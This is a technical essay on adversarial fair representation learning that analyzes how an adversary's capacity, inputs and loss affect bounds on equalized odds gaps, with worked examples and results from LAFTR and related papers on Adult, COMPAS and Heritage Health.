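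Training could make this worse. Suppose the encoder moves some members of group 0 with $Y = 0$ from $Z = 1$ to $Z = 2$, so that their probabilities become 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Both groups now have $Z = 1$ equally often for each label, so the limited adversary scores zero, and even a very large adversarial weight will not make the encoder change anything further. But the probabilities at $Z = 3$ have not changed, so the classifier still has a gap of 0.4, and the best possible adversary still scores 0.4.

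### Why a limited adversary gives a bound in the wrong direction

An owner who wants to limit the gap should minimize $L(h^*)$. Training minimizes the score of an actual adversary $\hat h$, which has limited capacity and may not have finished learning. The two inequalities that hold are

$$L(\hat h) \le L(h^*) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_{\text{sum}}(g) \le L(h^*).$$

Both $L(\hat h)$ and the gap are at most $L(h^*)$, but either can be the larger of the two. Lowering $L(\hat h)$ only lowers a lower bound on $L(h^*)$, and $L(h^*)$ itself can stay the same, as it did in the example.

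Computing $L(h^*)$ directly would solve the problem, but an ordinary neural network makes this infeasible. The best adversary has to know how probable each $z$ is in each group. *Fair Normalizing Flows* explains that an ordinary encoder can map many different records to the same $z$, so that nobody can calculate these probabilities even if they know the distribution of the original data. *FARE* accordingly describes LAFTR's training as an approximate optimization of an approximation to a certificate that nobody can compute. (Some later methods restrict the encoder so that an upper bound becomes computable.)

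The theorem is still a useful guide to design. It identifies the right score and shows that the adversary must take both $Z$ and the label as input. It also explains why the adversary's strength matters: the closer $L(\hat h)$ comes to $L(h^*)$, the smaller the gap the adversary can miss. But a low adversary score at the end of training does not guarantee fairness, and experiments with stronger classifiers have confirmed that it can be misleading.

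### Which classifiers a limited adversary still covers

A limited adversary's score still caps the gap of some classifiers. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of rules that the adversary can use for one label, and suppose that training finds the best of them for each label. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains both $g$ and $1 - g$, the same proof shows that the adversary's score caps the gap of $g$. Ganin and colleagues call such a set symmetric and note that most common neural networks have this property, because reversing the signs of the output weights and bias swaps the two answers. In the three-value example, the limited adversary's score of 0.2 caps the gap of a classifier that predicts 1 when $Z$ is 2 or 3, whose gap is exactly 0.2.

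Feeding the label into a single network can break this condition. A linear adversary that receives $y$ as an extra input guesses group 1 when $uz + wy + c$ is positive. The label shifts the threshold on $z$ but cannot reverse the sign of $u$. Suppose that $Z$ is 0 or 1. When $Y = 0$, $Z = 1$ has probability 0.2 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1. When $Y = 1$, the probabilities are 0.7 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1. The classifier $g = Z$ has a gap of 0.4. To match this gap, the linear adversary would have to treat $Z = 1$ as a sign of group 1 when $Y = 0$ and of group 0 when $Y = 1$. It can't, so its best score is 0.2. Two separate linear adversaries, one for each label, would score 0.4.

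The bigger difficulty is that the owner has to choose $\mathcal{H}$ before knowing what models users will train. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, considered an adversary class large enough to contain nearly every model a user might choose. They rejected it because it would take too much computation and an adversary with so many parameters would make the learned model more variable. They instead used a very small class, consisting of single sigmoid units $\sigma(\theta^\top z + \mu)$, and scored each unit by the difference between its average outputs in the two groups.

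Kim and colleagues proved that the largest difference over all units in this class is zero only if the two groups have identical distributions. In the earlier case, group 0 has $z = 0$ and group 1 is split between $-1$ and $+1$, and a linear adversary with the log loss detected nothing. A steep sigmoid with its threshold at 0.5 outputs nearly 1 for half of group 1 and nearly 0 for everyone else, so the difference approaches 0.5. That is only half the true total variation distance of 1, but it would still give the encoder a signal.

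In practice, an encoder never makes the difference exactly zero, and the guarantee weakens quickly as the difference moves away from zero. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ReLU integral probability metric and its applications*, replaced the sigmoid with a ReLU unit, which outputs $\max(0, \theta^\top z + \mu)$. They proved a cap on the demographic parity gap of every prediction model with a given smoothness $\beta$, which is roughly its number of well-behaved derivatives. If $\delta$ is the ReLU distance and $d$ is the number of dimensions of $Z$, the cap is $c\,\delta$ for very smooth models ($\beta > (d+3)/2$) and $c\,\delta^{2\beta/(d+3)}$ for less smooth ones, where $c$ is a constant. With eight dimensions, as in LAFTR's experiment on Adult, and $\beta = 1$, the exponent is $2/11$. A distance of 0.01 then gives a cap of $0.43\,c$, and a cap of $0.1\,c$ requires a distance of about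 0.000003.

These results also concern scores, whereas the equalized odds gap concerns decisions. Suppose a model gives everyone in group 0 a score of 0.49 and everyone in group 1 a score of 0.51. The average scores differ by only 0.02, but a cut-off of 0.5 accepts all of group 1 and none of group 0. Park and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover such a cut-off, because it requires a function that changes gradually with the score. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) proves a cap within each label, as equalized odds requires, for a limited class of smooth functions. For a sharp decision rule, it raises the cap by twice the error with which that class can approximate the rule. The full total variation distance needs no such correction, because it already covers every yes-or-no rule.

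If users will train only logistic regressions, the owner can at least find the best adversary of the same kind. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) points out that the loss of a logistic regression is convex, so it has no misleading local minima and training provably reaches the optimum. Reaching the optimum does not by itself cap the gap, though, because the regression with the lowest log loss need not have the highest success rates. In the example with group 1 on both sides of zero, the optimal regression has $u = 0$ and detects nothing, while a linear rule with its threshold at 0.5 would score 0.5 for each label.

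### Converting accuracy into a cap

Papers usually report an adversary's accuracy, not its score. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates in the two groups, is easy to convert. If $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the best possible adversary's balanced accuracies for the two labels, then $s_y = 2b_y$ and

$$\Delta_{\text{sum}}(g) \le 2(b_0 + b_1) - 2.$$

When both labels have the same balanced accuracy, the caps are:

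| Best balanced accuracy within each label | Cap on the equalized odds gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 51% | 0.04 |
| 55% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.40 |
| 75% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 2.00 |

The cap rises by 0.04 for every percentage point of the adversary's balanced accuracy, so the gap can be large even when the adversary does only slightly better than chance. On COMPAS, an adversary that sees only the outcome and whether the score was low guesses race with a balanced accuracy of 60.7% among people with no new arrest and 59.9% among the others. Both are about ten points above chance, and together they correspond to a gap of 0.411.

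Some papers report errors instead. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) relates total variation distance to the smallest balanced error rate, halved so that a coin toss gets 0.5. The distance is one minus twice this error rate. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) derives the same relation from the optimal adversary. Ganin and colleagues use $2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error of a classifier trained to tell the two sets of examples apart. Their measure runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the total variation distance, so putting it directly into the cap gives a number twice as large as necessary.

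Ordinary accuracy cannot be converted to a distance when the groups differ in size. For example, Madras and colleagues' probe on Heritage Health had an accuracy of 76.1%, with about 74% of patients in the larger age group. The probe could have been right about everybody in the larger group and 8% of the smaller one, which gives a balanced accuracy of 54% and a distance of 0.08. It could also have been right about everybody in the smaller group and 68% of the larger one, which gives a balanced accuracy of 84% and a distance of 0.68. The reported accuracy also covers all patients together rather than each outcome separately, so even the balanced figure would concern demographic parity, not equalized odds.

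The conversion also needs the accuracy of the best possible adversary. If the formula uses the accuracy of an actual adversary or probe instead, it gives only a lower limit on the cap. A result of 0.2 then means the true cap is at least 0.2.

### Why actual gaps can be far below the cap

Even the exact cap can be loose, because the adversary receives the true label as an input and the classifier doesn't. The adversary can therefore apply unrelated rules to $z$ for people with $Y = 0$ and people with $Y = 1$, while the classifier must apply the same rule to everyone.

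A small change to the three-value example makes the largest possible gap smaller than the best adversary's score. For group 1 with $Y = 0$, change the probabilities from 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Both distances are still 0.2, so the best adversary still scores 0.4. To do so, it now has to separate $Z = 1$ from the other values when $Y = 0$, while it has to separate $Z = 2$ from $Z = 3$ when $Y = 1$. No single classifier can do both. Isolating $Z = 1$ gives a gap of 0.2, and isolating either $Z = 2$ or $Z = 3$ gives 0.3. Reversing the predictions doesn't change the gap, and predicting the same answer for everyone gives zero, so the largest possible gap is 0.3.

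The more common reason is that the cap allows for a hostile user, while an indifferent user ignores differences in $Z$ that do not help predict the outcome. An encoder trained to lower the cap removes those differences too, which sometimes lowers accuracy. That loss of accuracy makes sense if the owner fears hostile users, but it may be unnecessary if the owner knows that users only want accurate predictions.

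### What finite data add

Everything so far assumes that the owner knows the true distributions of $Z$, but in practice the owner has only a sample. An unlimited adversary is useless on a sample because, if $Z$ is continuous, no two people are likely to share exactly the same value. The adversary could then memorize everyone's group and score 2 even if the groups had identical distributions. An estimate therefore needs either a limited adversary or smoothed data. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* compares smoothed distributions, for which the error in the estimated distance is at most the sum of the errors in the two groups' estimated distributions.

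When the adversary is limited to a class of classifiers, a larger class covers more of the classifiers that users might train, but the owner can estimate its best score less precisely. Ganin and colleagues cite a result in which the true distance is at most the estimate plus a term that depends on the sample size and on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 100 and 10,000 people in each group, this term is about 0.46 on the total variation scale at 95% confidence. A margin that wide would make the cap almost useless, although worst-case formulas usually overstate the error. The ReLU class does better, since Park and colleagues' estimate converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ whatever the number of dimensions.

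Testing a fixed adversary on fresh data requires much less data. *Fair Normalizing Flows* gives a formula for the number of people needed in each group. It takes about 3,500 people per group to be 95% sure that the true distance exceeds the estimate by no more than 0.05. With 560 per group, roughly the number of high-earning women in Adult's test set, the margin is 0.125. In that paper, the fixed adversary is the optimal one for the estimated densities. If the owner tests an ordinary trained adversary instead, fresh data give an unbiased estimate of that adversary's score, but that score is only a lower bound on the best possible adversary's score.

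Equalized odds needs such an estimate for each label, and the chances of error add up. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) therefore splits the allowed chance of error between the labels. To be 95% sure that both differences are at most 0.05, it requires 97.5% confidence for each label. This limits the max form of the gap to 0.05, but the sum could be as high as 0.10.

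## What information must the adversary be given?

The cap on the equalized odds gap holds for an adversary that receives both the representation $Z$ and the true label. Many published adversaries lack one of these inputs. Some don't receive the label, and others receive the label but are given only the classifier's prediction instead of $Z$.

### An adversary without the label

The earlier example in which $Z$ always equals the outcome in group 0 and its opposite in group 1 shows what an adversary can miss without the label. Suppose again that each outcome occurs in half of each group.

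| | $Y=0$ | $Y=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | $Z=0$ | $Z=1$ |
| Group 1 | $Z=1$ | $Z=0$ |

Half of each group has $Z = 1$, so an adversary that is given only $Z$ can predict the group no better than chance, however large its network, and the encoder gets no useful signal from it. But a classifier that outputs $Z$ has an equalized odds gap of 2, the maximum. An adversary that was also given the label could identify everyone's group without error.

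If the groups are equally large, this classifier is right only half the time, and an indifferent user, who cares only about accuracy, has no reason to choose it. If group 0 makes up two thirds of the population, as men do in the Adult dataset, the classifier is right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant guess. An indifferent user would then pick the most unfair classifier possible.

In this example, an adversary without the label finds nothing only because the two base rates add up to 1. With base rates $p_0$ and $p_1$, the distance between the whole groups' distributions of $Z$ is $|p_0 + p_1 - 1|$. At the COMPAS base rates of 0.400 and 0.529, the distance would be 0.07, so the adversary would still find almost nothing. At the Adult base rates of 0.310 and 0.113, it would be 0.58. The gap is 2 in all these cases, so what the adversary misses depends on the base rates in the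 data.

An adversary without the label also makes the opposite mistake of penalizing a representation that reveals only the outcome. On Adult, it would score such a representation at about 0.20, the difference in base rates, and the encoder could lower that score only by removing information that users need. Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about chest X-rays in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. In their data, 28.5% of patients aged up to 40 and 45.6% of those over 60 had fluid around the lungs, so hiding age from an adversary may also hide signs of disease.

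Madras and colleagues trained encoders on the Adult dataset with and without giving the adversary the label. At small gaps, giving it the label tended to produce the best accuracy for a given equalized odds gap, while withholding the label tended to produce the best accuracy for a given demographic parity gap. These advantages were less consistent at larger gaps, which they attributed to unstable training.

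### How to supply the label

The simplest method is to append $Y$ to the adversary's input, but a linear adversary still gives $Z$ the same weight for both labels, so it cannot reverse its rule from one label to the other. In the example above, with groups of equal size, a linear adversary trained with the log loss on $Z$ and $Y$ learns zero for both weights and still detects nothing.

In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) designed an adversary that uses the label more fully, for use with text classifiers. It passes the classifier's last hidden layer through small networks called projectors, one shared by all classes and one for each class. For a person with label $j$, the adversary adds the outputs of the shared projector and projector $j$, then predicts the group from the sum. This lets it learn a different rule for each label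 while sharing what the labels have in common.

The experiments used two tasks. Moji consists of tweets, with a happy or sad emoji as the label and the author's race, inferred from dialect, as the sensitive attribute. Its training set is deliberately skewed so that 80% of tweets in African American English are happy and 80% of those in Standard American English are sad. Sentiment alone therefore predicts race correctly 80% of the time, which makes Moji a hard test for an adversary that lacks the label. Bios consists of online biographies, with 28 professions as labels and four groups formed from gender and economic status.

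For each method, the team selected the fairest model that lost at most 5% of accuracy on development data, then evaluated it on test data. The gaps below, in percentage points, are 100 minus the published fairness scores.

| Adversary | Moji accuracy | Moji gap | Bios accuracy | Bios gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 38.8 | 81.5 | 44.5 |
| Without the label | 68.1 | 7.1 | 77.2 | 38.0 |
| Without the label, larger network | 72.5 | 8.0 | 77.9 | 37.9 |
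| Label appended to the input | 67.9 | 6.3 | 77.6 | 40.1 |
| Label used through projectors | 70.3 | 4.8 | 77.6 | 36.3 |

These gaps are calculated differently from the usual equalized odds gap. On Moji, the gap is the root mean square of the two differences in error rates, and their sum is 1.4 to 2 times as large. The projectors' gap of 4.8 points corresponds to a sum of 0.07 to 0.10, and the gap of 7.1 points for the adversary without the label corresponds to 0.10 to 0.14. On Bios, the measure adds up deviations over four groups, so its gaps are not comparable with those on Moji.

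The larger network is a useful control. The projectors roughly triple the adversary's parameters on Moji, from 181,202 to 542,402, and multiply them by 28 on Bios. An adversary with even more parameters but no label did not match them, so size alone does not explain the lower gaps. Appending the label also did worse than the projectors, and on Bios it did worse than leaving the label out. This adversary had hidden layers and could in principle have learned a separate rule for each label, so the trouble probably lay in training. (Separate adversaries for each class gave gaps close to those of the projectors.)

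Han and colleagues' results are in the direction the theory predicts, but they don't establish how large the benefit is. They ran each model five times, and the standard deviation of the gap on Moji was 4.1 points without the label and 1.2 with the projectors. The difference in the average gap was 2.3 points, which is only slightly larger than its standard error, and the same is true of the difference on Bios. They present their method as consistently better, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

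### An adversary that sees only the prediction

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) attaches the adversary to the classifier's output instead of to a hidden representation. The adversary receives only the prediction $\hat Y$ for demographic parity, and both $\hat Y$ and $Y$ for equalized odds. For equal opportunity, it receives $\hat Y$ and trains only on people with the relevant outcome. In each case $\hat Y$ is the classifier's continuous score, because gradients cannot pass through a yes-or-no decision.

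They also changed the update. Let $W$ be the classifier's weights, $L_P$ its prediction loss and $L_A$ the adversary's loss. The classifier descends along

$$\nabla_W L_P - \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A} \nabla_W L_P - \alpha \nabla_W L_A,$$

where $\alpha$ is the adversarial weight. The last term is ordinary gradient reversal. The middle term is new. It removes from the classifier's gradient the part that lies along the adversary's gradient, so that improving the prediction does not help the adversary as a side effect.

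In the toy minibatch of eight people, the gradients for $w_1$ and $w_2$ were $(-0.327, -0.077)$ for the classifier's loss and $(-0.077, -0.327)$ for the adversary's. Since the classifier's weight $v$ was 1, an adversary that reads the classifier's score before the sigmoid would have the same gradients. Projecting the classifier's gradient onto the adversary's gives $(-0.034, -0.146)$, and subtracting this projection from the classifier's gradient leaves $(-0.293, +0.069)$. The weight on the group feature therefore falls even when $\alpha$ is zero, whereas plain gradient reversal needed an adversary weight of at least 0.23. This protection holds only for small steps and for the current adversary.

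Zhang and colleagues offer a two-part guarantee. First, the classifier's prediction doesn't help the adversary if the adversary's loss is convex in its own weights and concave in the classifier's, some setting of the classifier's weights gives everyone the same output, and both networks converge. Second, if the adversary is also the best possible one, so that no other could predict $A$ better from $\hat Y$ and $Y$ than from $Y$ alone, the classifier satisfies equalized odds. The second part nearly restates the definition of equalized odds, and the first requires conditions that most neural networks don't meet, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

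### What the adversary's formula leaves out

In the experiment on Adult, the classifier was a logistic regression and the adversary had only a few parameters. The adversary converts the classifier's score into a number $s$ close to 0 or 1, then predicts sex from $s$, $sY$, $s(1-Y)$ and a constant. The products let it treat a positive prediction differently for each label. Appending $Y$ as a separate input would not allow this.

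Zhang and colleagues wanted an adversary that could learn any function of the label and the yes-or-no prediction, but this formula does not allow that. When $s$ is 0, all three inputs are 0, so the adversary has no access to the labels of people with a negative prediction. It can only use the negative prediction itself to guess sex, and the classifier can only prevent this by equalizing the overall rates of negative predictions between the sexes, which is demographic parity. This may explain why, as they report, early models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They addressed the problem by raising $\alpha$ with the square root of the number of steps while shrinking the step size. Adding $Y$ as a fourth input would be a simpler fix.

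Two widely available software libraries implement the method. An early version of AIF360 gives the adversary exactly the same three inputs. Fairlearn gives it the classifier's scores and, for equalized odds, the label y. However, Fairlearn's default constraint is demographic parity, so the adversary does not receive the label unless the user changes that setting. Its default networks also have no hidden layers, which makes the adversary linear in the score and the label.

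This default matters when a classifier is less accurate for one group. Suppose both error rates are 0.1 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1, for a gap of 0.4. A positive prediction then makes a person more likely to be in group 1 if $Y=0$, but less likely if $Y=1$. If the four combinations of group and label are equally common and the scores are close to 0 or 1, the best linear adversary under the log loss gives both inputs a weight of zero and fails to detect the gap. It would do better on the COMPAS score, which was high more often for Black defendants whatever the outcome. A hidden layer of three units, as in the examples in Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation* guide, would be enough to represent the rule that the linear adversary misses, although those examples train for demographic parity.

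### The results on Adult

Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier once with the adversary and once without, and published the full table of errors for 16,281 people.

| | Women, without | Women, with | Men, without | Men, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.025 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.070 |
| False negative rate | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.367 | 0.435 |

The equalized odds gap fell from 0.149 to 0.016, and accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The demographic parity gap also fell, but only from 0.172 to 0.100, so the final model did not reduce the equalized odds gap merely by reaching demographic parity.

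High-earning women gained almost nothing from the adversary, since the classifier missed 265 of 590 without it and 263 with it. The difference in false negative rates closed because the classifier missed 222 more high-earning men, and most of the reduction in the false positive difference came from wrongly predicting a high income for 193 more women. Equalized odds only requires error rates to be equal, whether they fall in one group or rise in the other.

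Neither remaining difference is statistically significant, but with only 590 high-earning women, the test could not rule out a difference of about five percentage points in false negative rates. This is still a good result for such a simple method, but it applies to a single finished classifier, and the method produces no representation for others to use.

### A direct penalty on one classifier

An output-only adversary turns out to be a roundabout way of computing the gap. Suppose that the classifier's prediction is 0 or 1 and that the adversary's score is the group-normalized one from the theorem. For each label, the adversary can then only copy the prediction, reverse it or always guess the same group. A constant guess adds nothing to its score, so its best choice is the copying or reversing adversary from the proof, and

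$$\max_h L(h) = \Delta_{\text{sum}}(g).$$

With this adversary, the training objective becomes the classifier's loss plus $\gamma$ times the classifier's equalized odds gap. Madras and colleagues point out that this is the same as a common fairness penalty, which needs no adversary.

The equivalence is looser in practice. The best adversary given the continuous score measures the total variation distance between the groups' scores within each label, which limits the gap at every cut-off. Log loss gives a different penalty, which also reaches zero when that distance is zero. Zhang and colleagues stress that a learned adversary also works without modification when the outcome or the sensitive attribute is continuous. Because its input is so small, the adversary needs little capacity, however complex the classifier is.

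Franco and colleagues compared a direct penalty with gradient reversal on skin lesions and chest X-rays. The penalty was the variance, within each true class, of the groups' average predicted probabilities. The gradient reversal adversary received the representation but not the label. Neither method was consistently better. On the X-rays, one of their simulated quantum classifiers had an AUC (the probability of ranking a random sick patient above a random healthy one) of 0.820 with gradient reversal and 0.786 with the penalty, while another had 0.779 with gradient reversal and 0.817 with the penalty. The standard deviations over five runs were about 0.03, and they measured fairness by gaps in AUC and in positive rates, not in error rates, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better for equalized odds.

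An output-only adversary limits the gap of only one classifier, $g$, and a user may train another. A toy problem from Zhang and colleagues shows how a classifier's score can hide the group even when its inputs reveal it. The inputs are the group $r$, which is 0 or 1, and a measurement $u$ that is on average one unit higher in group 1. After training for demographic parity, the classifier's score depended on $0.6u - 0.6r + 0.6$. Since $u - r$ has the same distribution in both groups, the score reveals nothing about $r$. The classifier achieves this by using $r$ to cancel the group difference in $u$. A network can do the same in its last layer while the layer before still contains $r$, so anyone who received that earlier layer could read off the group.

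An adversary given $Z$ can compute anything that $g$ computes, so its best score is at least as high as that of an output-only adversary. Giving the adversary $Z$ is essential if the owner will release $Z$, but it is unnecessary and may reduce accuracy if the owner will release only a single classifier's decisions.

### The transfer test on Heritage Health

Madras and colleagues tested the difference on new tasks. They trained encoders on the full Heritage Health training set, with the Charlson index as the label and age over 70 as the sensitive attribute. They then froze each encoder and divided the test set of about 20,000 patients into three parts for training, validating and testing new classifiers. Each new task was to predict whether a patient had filed an insurance claim that year for a given group of medical conditions. They used the ten most common of the dataset's 46 groups, with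 base rates from 9% to 60%. The new classifiers had one hidden layer and a loss with no fairness term.

The experiment compared LAFTR, whose adversary saw $Z$ and the Charlson label, with four other methods. One was a classifier that learned each task directly from the raw data. The other three used hidden layers of networks trained to predict the Charlson index, one with no fairness measure, one with a direct fairness penalty and one with an output-only adversary like that of Zhang and colleagues. The table gives the equalized odds gap for each task, labelled by its code in the dataset. The means in the last row are computed from the ten published figures.

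| Task | Adversary sees $Z$ (LAFTR) | Adversary sees output | Direct penalty | No fairness measure | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METAB3 | 0.439 | 0.478 | 0.436 | 0.579 | 0.510 |
| MSC2A3 | 0.281 | 0.378 | 0.381 | 0.370 | 0.362 |
| NEUMENT | 0.199 | 0.450 | 0.332 | 0.419 | 0.419 |
| ARTHSPIN | 0.188 | 0.337 | 0.373 | 0.323 | 0.280 |
| SKNAUT | 0.155 | 0.315 | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.324 |
| GIBLEED | 0.110 | 0.187 | 0.141 | 0.176 | 0.189 |
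| MISCHRT | 0.095 | 0.206 | 0.171 | 0.213 | 0.217 |
| RESPR4 | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.223 | 0.160 | 0.181 |
| INFEC4 | 0.044 | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.106 |
| TRAUMA | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Mean | 0.158 | 0.249 | 0.232 | 0.244 | 0.261 |

LAFTR had the smallest gap on seven of the ten tasks. Its mean gap of 0.158 is about 40% below the raw-data baseline, although the paper's text gives the average improvement as about 20%, which does not match its table. The output-only adversary did no better than the network with no fairness measure. It did about as well as the direct penalty, as expected if these two methods are nearly the same. According to Madras and colleagues, LAFTR lost only marginally more accuracy than the other models.

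The accuracy of the probes for age is consistent with this. They predicted age with 76.1% accuracy from LAFTR's representation and 78.4% from the directly penalized network's. Accuracy on the output-only adversary's representation was 78.7%, the same as with no fairness measure, so training against that adversary hid no information about age that the probe could use.

A second metric, maximum mean discrepancy, could have been misleading. It compares the two groups' averages of many smooth functions of $Z$ and is zero when their distributions are identical. For a version of the output-only model with a decoder, it was $3.4 \times 10^{-5}$, close to LAFTR's $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$ and far below the $1.1 \times 10^{-2}$ of the network with no fairness measure, but the probe still predicted age just as well as before.

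The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of the adversary's input. LAFTR's encoder learned to reconstruct the data without a classifier, but an output-only adversary needs one, so the encoders differed in more than their adversaries' inputs. The table has no error bars, and a difference such as 0.019 against 0.020 is not meaningful. LAFTR's gap on METAB3 was still 0.439, larger than that of the COMPAS score. Even so, the consistent advantage on most tasks, along with the probe results, is good evidence that access to $Z$ helps when others will reuse the representation.

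### Labels that the adversary never received

The theorem does not explain LAFTR's success on the new tasks, because it covers only the label that the adversary received.

No result of this kind can hold for every new label. A counterexample exists for any representation $Z$, even one for which the best adversary with label $Y$ scores zero. For any classifier $g$ that predicts both 0 and 1 in each group, we can define a new label $Y'$ that equals $g(Z)$ in group 0 and $1 - g(Z)$ in group 1. Then $g$ is always right in group 0 and always wrong in group 1, so its gap is 2. An adversary that received $Y$ can no more detect this gap than the adversary at the start of this section could. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves more generally that a representation designed without a task's labelling rule cannot guarantee equalized odds on that task.

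Such a label is contrived, but knowing the tasks in advance does not fully solve the problem either. *Impossibility results for fair representations* also proves that, except in trivial cases, no representation can guarantee equalized odds for two different tasks while allowing accurate predictions on both. For example, suppose that $Z$ allows perfect prediction of both the Charlson label and a heart condition, and that among patients with a positive Charlson label, 40% of the older and 20% of the younger have the heart condition. A hostile user could predict the heart condition and present the result as a prediction of the Charlson label. The false negative rates would be 60% for older patients and 80% for younger ones, so the gap would be at least 0.2. To prevent this for both labels, each would have to be independent of age among patients with the same value of the other. If every combination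 of the two labels occurs, that is possible only when both labels are independent of age.

An owner who does not know the tasks can aim for a weaker guarantee. *Fair Representation* (2021) guarantees approximate fairness by several measures on unknown tasks, but the representation then separates people with different outcomes less well. Demographic parity is even easier to guarantee because it does not involve a label. If $Z$ has the same distribution in both groups, every classifier trained on it satisfies demographic parity, whatever the task. An adversary without the label is therefore the right choice for demographic parity, although the guarantee fails once the population changes.

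LAFTR probably did as well as it did because real tasks are usually related. Madras and colleagues report similar transfer results with their other adversarial objectives, including the demographic parity objective, whose adversary never receives a label. On these ten tasks, giving the adversary the Charlson label seems to have mattered less than giving it $Z$.

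## Which loss should the adversary be trained on?

An adversary with the right inputs can still miss group differences if its loss does not reward finding them. Ganin et al. and Edwards & Storkey used cross-entropy loss. Madras et al. replaced it with a group-normalized L1 loss, which averages the adversary's absolute error within each group, or within each combination of group and label, and adds up the averages. Minimizing this loss maximizes the score from their theorem, which is the difference between the adversary's average outputs in the two groups. Minimizing cross-entropy does not necessarily maximize that score, and Madras et al. argue that this matters most when one group is much larger than the other.

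### The toy table

Their example has a representation with only two values and these joint probabilities:

| | $A=0$ | $A=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $Z=0$ | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| $Z=1$ | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Group 1 makes up 5% of the population. In that group 40% of people have $Z=1$, compared with 3.2% in group 0, so the total variation distance is 0.368.

Cross-entropy is lowest when the adversary outputs the true probability of group 1 for each value of $Z$. That is $0.03/0.95 = 0.032$ for $Z=0$ and $0.02/0.05 = 0.4$ for $Z=1$. Both are below 0.5, so an adversary that has to name a group always names group 0, and it finds a difference of 0. The group-normalized L1 adversary does best by guessing group 1 whenever $Z=1$, which scores $0.92/0.95 + 0.02/0.05 - 1 = 0.368$, the full distance. (The paper gives the cross-entropy adversary's log-likelihood as −0.051, which is the logarithm of 0.95. The table implies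 −0.167.)

This shows a real problem, but it depends on rounding the adversary's outputs, and the encoder trains against the unrounded ones. The unrounded outputs average 0.043 in group 0 and 0.179 in group 1, a difference of 0.14. The adversary's loss is 0.167 nats, compared with 0.199 for an adversary that used only the group sizes. The encoder can therefore reduce the adversary's success by hiding $Z$, although the signal is weak.

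Without normalization, the L1 loss would be worse than cross-entropy here. The adversary would output 0 for both values of $Z$, because group 0 outnumbers group 1 by three to two even among people with $Z=1$. Its outputs would therefore be the same for both groups.

Normalization also works for cross-entropy. Balanced cross-entropy weights each person by the inverse of their group's frequency, and the best output becomes

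$$h^*(z) = \frac{P(z \mid A=1)}{P(z \mid A=0) + P(z \mid A=1)}.$$

In the toy table this is 0.38 for $Z=0$ and 0.93 for $Z=1$. Rounding now gives the right rule and recovers the full 0.368. The example is therefore a reason to account for imbalance, but not a reason to reject the log loss itself.

### Imbalance within each label

The imbalance on Adult is milder overall but severe among high earners, where the adversary matters most for equalized odds. About 67% of the people are men, so a cross-entropy adversary predicts that someone is a woman only if their $z$ is at least twice as common among women as among men. Among high earners, about 85% are men, so $z$ must be at least 5.6 times as common among the women as among the men.

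The unrounded signal also weights the two labels unequally. Ordinary cross-entropy penalizes a small difference between the groups within a label in proportion to the share of people with that label times the product of the two groups' shares within it. With Adult's base rates, a difference among high earners counts less than a fifth as much as a similar difference among low earners. The equalized odds gap counts differences in false negative and false positive rates equally, but training against ordinary cross-entropy puts little pressure on the encoder to reduce the difference in false negative rates. Group-normalized L1 removes this imbalance, as does cross-entropy weighted by both group and label.

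Neither loss can make up for a lack of data, however. A minibatch of 64 people from Adult contains only two or three high-earning women on average, and either correction gives them a quarter of the total weight, which makes the gradients noisy.

### Efficiency and gradients

Zhao and colleagues defend cross-entropy because minimizing it is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, which they describe as asymptotically efficient and optimal. This means that, with enough data, no other standard method estimates the parameters more precisely. The result assumes that the adversary's network can represent the true probabilities, and it concerns how well those are estimated, whereas the cap on the gap depends on how well the adversary separates the groups. It is therefore a reason to expect less noise from cross-entropy, but it doesn't prove that an adversary trained on cross-entropy separates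 the groups better.

The gradients give a more practical reason. Let $s$ be the adversary's output after a sigmoid and $a$ the true group. With respect to the number that enters the sigmoid, the gradient of cross-entropy is $s - a$, while that of the absolute error is $s(1-s)$ for $a=0$ and $-s(1-s)$ for $a=1$. For somebody in group 1:

| Adversary's output $s$ | Cross-entropy gradient | L1 gradient |
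|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (confidently wrong) | −0.99 | −0.0099 |
| 0.50 (undecided) | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.99 (confidently right) | −0.01 | −0.0099 |

An L1 adversary that is confidently wrong learns about a hundred times more slowly than a cross-entropy adversary in the same position. This matters because the encoder keeps changing $Z$, which turns the adversary's correct guesses into wrong ones. When the adversary is confidently right, both losses give tiny gradients, so switching losses does not help the encoder hide group membership for the people whose group is easiest to detect.

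The L1 loss also pushes the adversary's outputs to the extremes. In the toy table its best outputs are exactly 0 and 1, which a sigmoid reaches only with infinite weights, and its gradients shrink as the outputs approach those values. The best outputs under balanced cross-entropy are 0.38 and 0.93. In *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019) also treat the choice of loss as determining the best adversary's strategy, though they aim only for demographic parity. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that L1 can be hard to optimize and other losses may be suitable.

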